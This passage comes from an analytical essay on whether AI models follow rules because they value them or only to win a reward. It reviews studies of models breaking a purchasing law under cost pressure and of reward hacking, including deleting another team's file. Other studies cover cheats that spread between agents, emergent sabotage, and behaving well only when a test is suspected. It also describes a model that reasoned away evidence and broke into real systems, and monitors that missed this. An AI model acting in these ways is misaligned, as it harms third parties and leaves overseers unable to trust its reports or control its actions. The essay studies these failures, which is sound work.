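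Across all the wordings and fines, average compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. These averages understate how lawful the models were, because in one of the three wordings the note said the rule wasn't mandatory, so a perfectly lawful agent could have bought from anyone. Another wording said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases. With that wording and no fine, compliance ranged from 19% for GLM 4.7 Flash to 100% for Qwen 3.5 Flash.

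Pressure from inside the company reduced compliance more than small fines did. A board policy of putting cost first cut compliance to between 0% and 4% in five models. When an employee said a deadline was urgent and the fine was small, every model's compliance fell to 9% or below. An extra instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked brought Qwen's compliance back to 100%, but no other model's rose above 45%. The deadline result is a little unfair to the models, though, because the certified suppliers took at least a week to deliver, so a model might have thought it had no lawful way to help.

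None of these models stood to gain anything for itself, because the company would keep the savings and pay the fine. A model that broke the rule was therefore more like the henchman in *Law-Following AI* than like Ash. The models were also fairly open about breaking the rule. In 96% of 6,743 violations, they mentioned the regulation while recommending a supplier that broke it.

### Training models to win customers

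Okamoto and colleagues tested finished models. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes or attention, and measured what else changed. For sales, a model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 real products, and twenty simulated customers, all played by another model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more like the winning pitch. In the more effective version of this training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou did the same with campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

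This is a very pure form of selection, since whatever wins gets copied. The table shows how often another AI model found each kind of misconduct in messages from before and after the second kind of training.

| Misconduct | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
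| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Misconduct rose in nine cases out of ten, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The trained models also won more often. The trained Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained version's about 56% of the time, and the result was almost the same when El and Zou showed such pairs of pitches to real people.

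The increases are small in absolute terms, and more than 97% of the sales pitches were still free of misrepresentation. Dishonesty and success also didn't always rise together. Qwen's pitches became more misleading without selling noticeably better, while Llama's posts won more attention and contained less disinformation. The results suggest that selecting for popularity tends to make models somewhat less honest when the audience can't check what they say. El and Zou went through the data only once, and nobody knows whether the effect would compound. If the rate of misrepresentation in Llama's pitches grew by 14% each round, as it did in this experiment, it would rise from 2.3% to about 31% after twenty rounds.

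### Cheating rates from 1% to 63%

Much larger models, with much more training than this, differ enormously. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One model deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

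That is close to a property offence, and some models very rarely did anything of this general kind. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Rates varied widely even within one company, which suggests that cheating isn't an unavoidable result of training for performance. Diplomats in New York also behaved very differently under the same rules, but AI developers can find out what they did differently with the models that rarely cheat, and copy it.

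In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reported less flattering results for the same two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. It gave five of their leading models cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated without being told to. UK AISI defined cheating as going outside the scope of the task or breaking an explicit rule. It regards its figures as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. When asked afterwards, the models said their actions were wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes one model that raised concerns about a forbidden action and then took it, and another that recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

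Evidence from ordinary use is scarcer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously overstated their success in around 2% of them and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%. These are perhaps the most useful figures for an employer, though most of the sessions may have offered little temptation to do either.

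### Cheats that other agents can see

When AI agents work in teams, one agent's cheating can lead others to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a copy of one of six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% cheated.

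Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". When given a different problem and an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These agents look like extreme versions of the conformists in the traffic light experiments. Programmers are often right to copy a working solution, so some of the agents may have applied a good habit in the wrong case. Still, the result suggests that a population of conformist Birches could change quickly after one visible seizure, even one that the courts later reversed.

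Learning to cheat can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi discusses an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage research, fake good behaviour and cooperate with malicious people. When the training described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but didn't develop the other behaviours.

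Anthropic's result bears on whether an AI like Cedar could stay honest with its partners while robbing everyone else. The first half suggests that respect for one rule is linked to respect for others, so an AI that learned to rob idle owners might also become a worse partner. But the second half suggests that changing how the training describes an act can break this link, so an AI that learned that humans' titles don't really count might take their land and stay scrupulous about everything else.

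### Why a clean record proves so little

A low cheating rate is good for users whatever causes it. But the cause matters to an owner worried about a time when nobody can punish an AI, and training doesn't determine what it is. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an Alignment Forum post, lists three sorts of motive that training could produce. "Fitness-seekers" want high scores, or the influence that comes with them, as an end. "Schemers" want that influence for the sake of some long-term goal. "Kludges" are combinations of narrower motives that happen to produce whatever behavior the training rewards. At their best, all three behave identically during training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats these three as central examples, not a complete list. Birch's respect for law could be part of a kludge, but so could a habit of behaving well whenever a task looks like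 a test.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be Ash or Birch. Ash recognises a staged temptation 99% of the time and steals only when it doesn't. Over 25 staged temptations, Ash gets through without stealing with probability

0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78

so a perfect record raises the chance that the model is Birch only from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.78), or 56%. A thousand temptations would catch Ash almost for certain. But if Ash recognised every test, or suspected one everywhere, no number of them would help.

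OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, and that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as another model, Sol. OpenAI lists the model's awareness of being tested as one of the limits on what such results mean.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model behaves well because it expects a reward, changing that expectation should change its behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) based a measurement on this idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. One set described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, and a company leadership that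 wants honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants.

Højmark and colleagues tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. Each version was given a programming task in which it promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish without it. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

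The late version closely resembles Ash, with a grader in place of the auditor. Anyone who saw it only when it expected honesty to be rewarded would have found it honest 91% of the time. This seems to be the clearest evidence so far that selection for performance can produce instrumental rather than terminal obedience. However, the evidence comes from unfinished models, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others.

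Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into the model because a capable model may suspect a trap if it is simply told what the grader wants. They mention that GPT-5.5 treated an open conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. They also checked the method on models whose aims they knew. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, describes three models trained to please the user, the grader or the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

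Some of the documents described an invented EU law that required a particular style of programming. As training continued, the model increasingly favoured the grader over other authorities, while its preferences among the others, including the law, stayed small. A strong preference for a law on programming style would be surprising, but the result gives no sign that training for capability instils respect for law as a side effect.

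Safety training might produce terminal obedience. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to break rules covertly. Højmark and colleagues report that this training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. A model that thinks about its grader may learn to follow rules only when doing so benefits it. The method's inventors also point out that it doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval in order to avoid modification or gain influence later. Neither model's obedience is terminal, but the second is probably more dangerous to owners because it has plans for the time after the grading stops.

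### A model that explained the evidence away

Ash and Birch both see their situation clearly. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models did not see theirs clearly. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which their task was to break into a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into real organisations' systems. This was wrong if the systems were real, and the models had plenty of evidence that they were.

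Anthropic looked most closely at Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in about 1% of cases. Researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model became more likely to say that they might be, but its actions hardly changed, and it mostly stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to access stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since.

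Anthropic found no goal beyond finishing the exercise and no attempt to hide anything. It calls the two failings biased reasoning and recklessness. An agent can care about following a rule and still break it by persuading itself that the rule doesn't apply. An AI manager that respected property might decide that an account was a dummy, or that its owner had died without heirs, and it would be more tempted to do so the larger the account was. Instilling terminal lawfulness would not be enough if the agent still misjudged the facts in its own favour.

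Asking the model only partly helped. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when it thought its operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the incident because the monitor accepted the reasoning too. This weakens the hope that owners could tell from an AI's written reasoning when it was considering theft.

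In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what it concludes.

### A better test of lawfulness

Anthropic's replays and the two-copy method of Højmark and colleagues have an advantage over a cheating rate because they change one thing that the model believes or sees and measure the effect. The same approach could test respect for property law. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that the law gives an unclaimed account to the owner's cousin, and another that it goes to a business partner, while giving both the same beliefs about what graders, users and developers want. Birch would pay the person entitled under the law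 it was taught. Researchers could then hold the law fixed and vary the model's beliefs about audits and penalties, which should change Ash's payments but not Birch's.

A test that can detect Cedar would also have to vary the owners (AIs and humans, active partners and retired ones) and the size of the prize. A model that leaves $100 alone under every belief may have only a weak form of terminal lawfulness, which would give little protection to someone who owns a city block.

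No single test of this kind would be conclusive, because a very capable model might doubt the beliefs that researchers tried to give it. Agreement between different kinds of evidence would be more convincing. It would be hard to explain a model's conduct as a performance if it didn't depend on the model's beliefs about rewards, if it was the same in real use as in tests, and if researchers who examined the model's internal workings found that it was considering the law and not the grader. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5 during its investigation, and the results weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. This indicates that researchers can learn something from such methods but are still a long way from being able to use them to certify a Birch.

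### Graders and markets

In today's training, as in competition among self-supporting AI workers, successful behavior becomes more common. But a model that fools its grader only becomes more likely to do so again. It earns no money to buy hardware or hire allies. A self-supporting AI that skimmed rents could spend the proceeds on running more copies of itself, which would increase the number of AIs that steal.

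Training also has someone in charge who wants the cheating to stop, while an open market does not. In a market, a customer who overlooks a theft keeps paying the thief. A developer that finds a flaw in a grader can repair it, and can add tasks that reward good conduct. Anthropic found that adding more training of this sort reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

In other ways, training may discourage honesty more than a market would. El and Zou's simulated customers never found out that a pitch was false, whereas real customers complain, sue and shop elsewhere. A model in training has no savings to forfeit and no trading partners to lose, so F, T and D in the seizure inequality are all close to zero unless it cares about being modified. An AI with a bank account and a reputation might therefore treat its partners better than today's test results suggest. But it would not have this reason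 to treat a retired owner better if the owner never looked at the accounts.

AI companies already face some market pressure that can affect how their models behave, since customers may prefer a model that finishes every task to one that admits failure. The two companies with the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test are among the industry's leaders, so this pressure hasn't yet made honesty uncompetitive. But those companies have money to spend on making their models behave, and a developer with no profits to spare would be closer to the small subcontractor in Shleifer's argument, which can't afford to be more scrupulous than its rivals.
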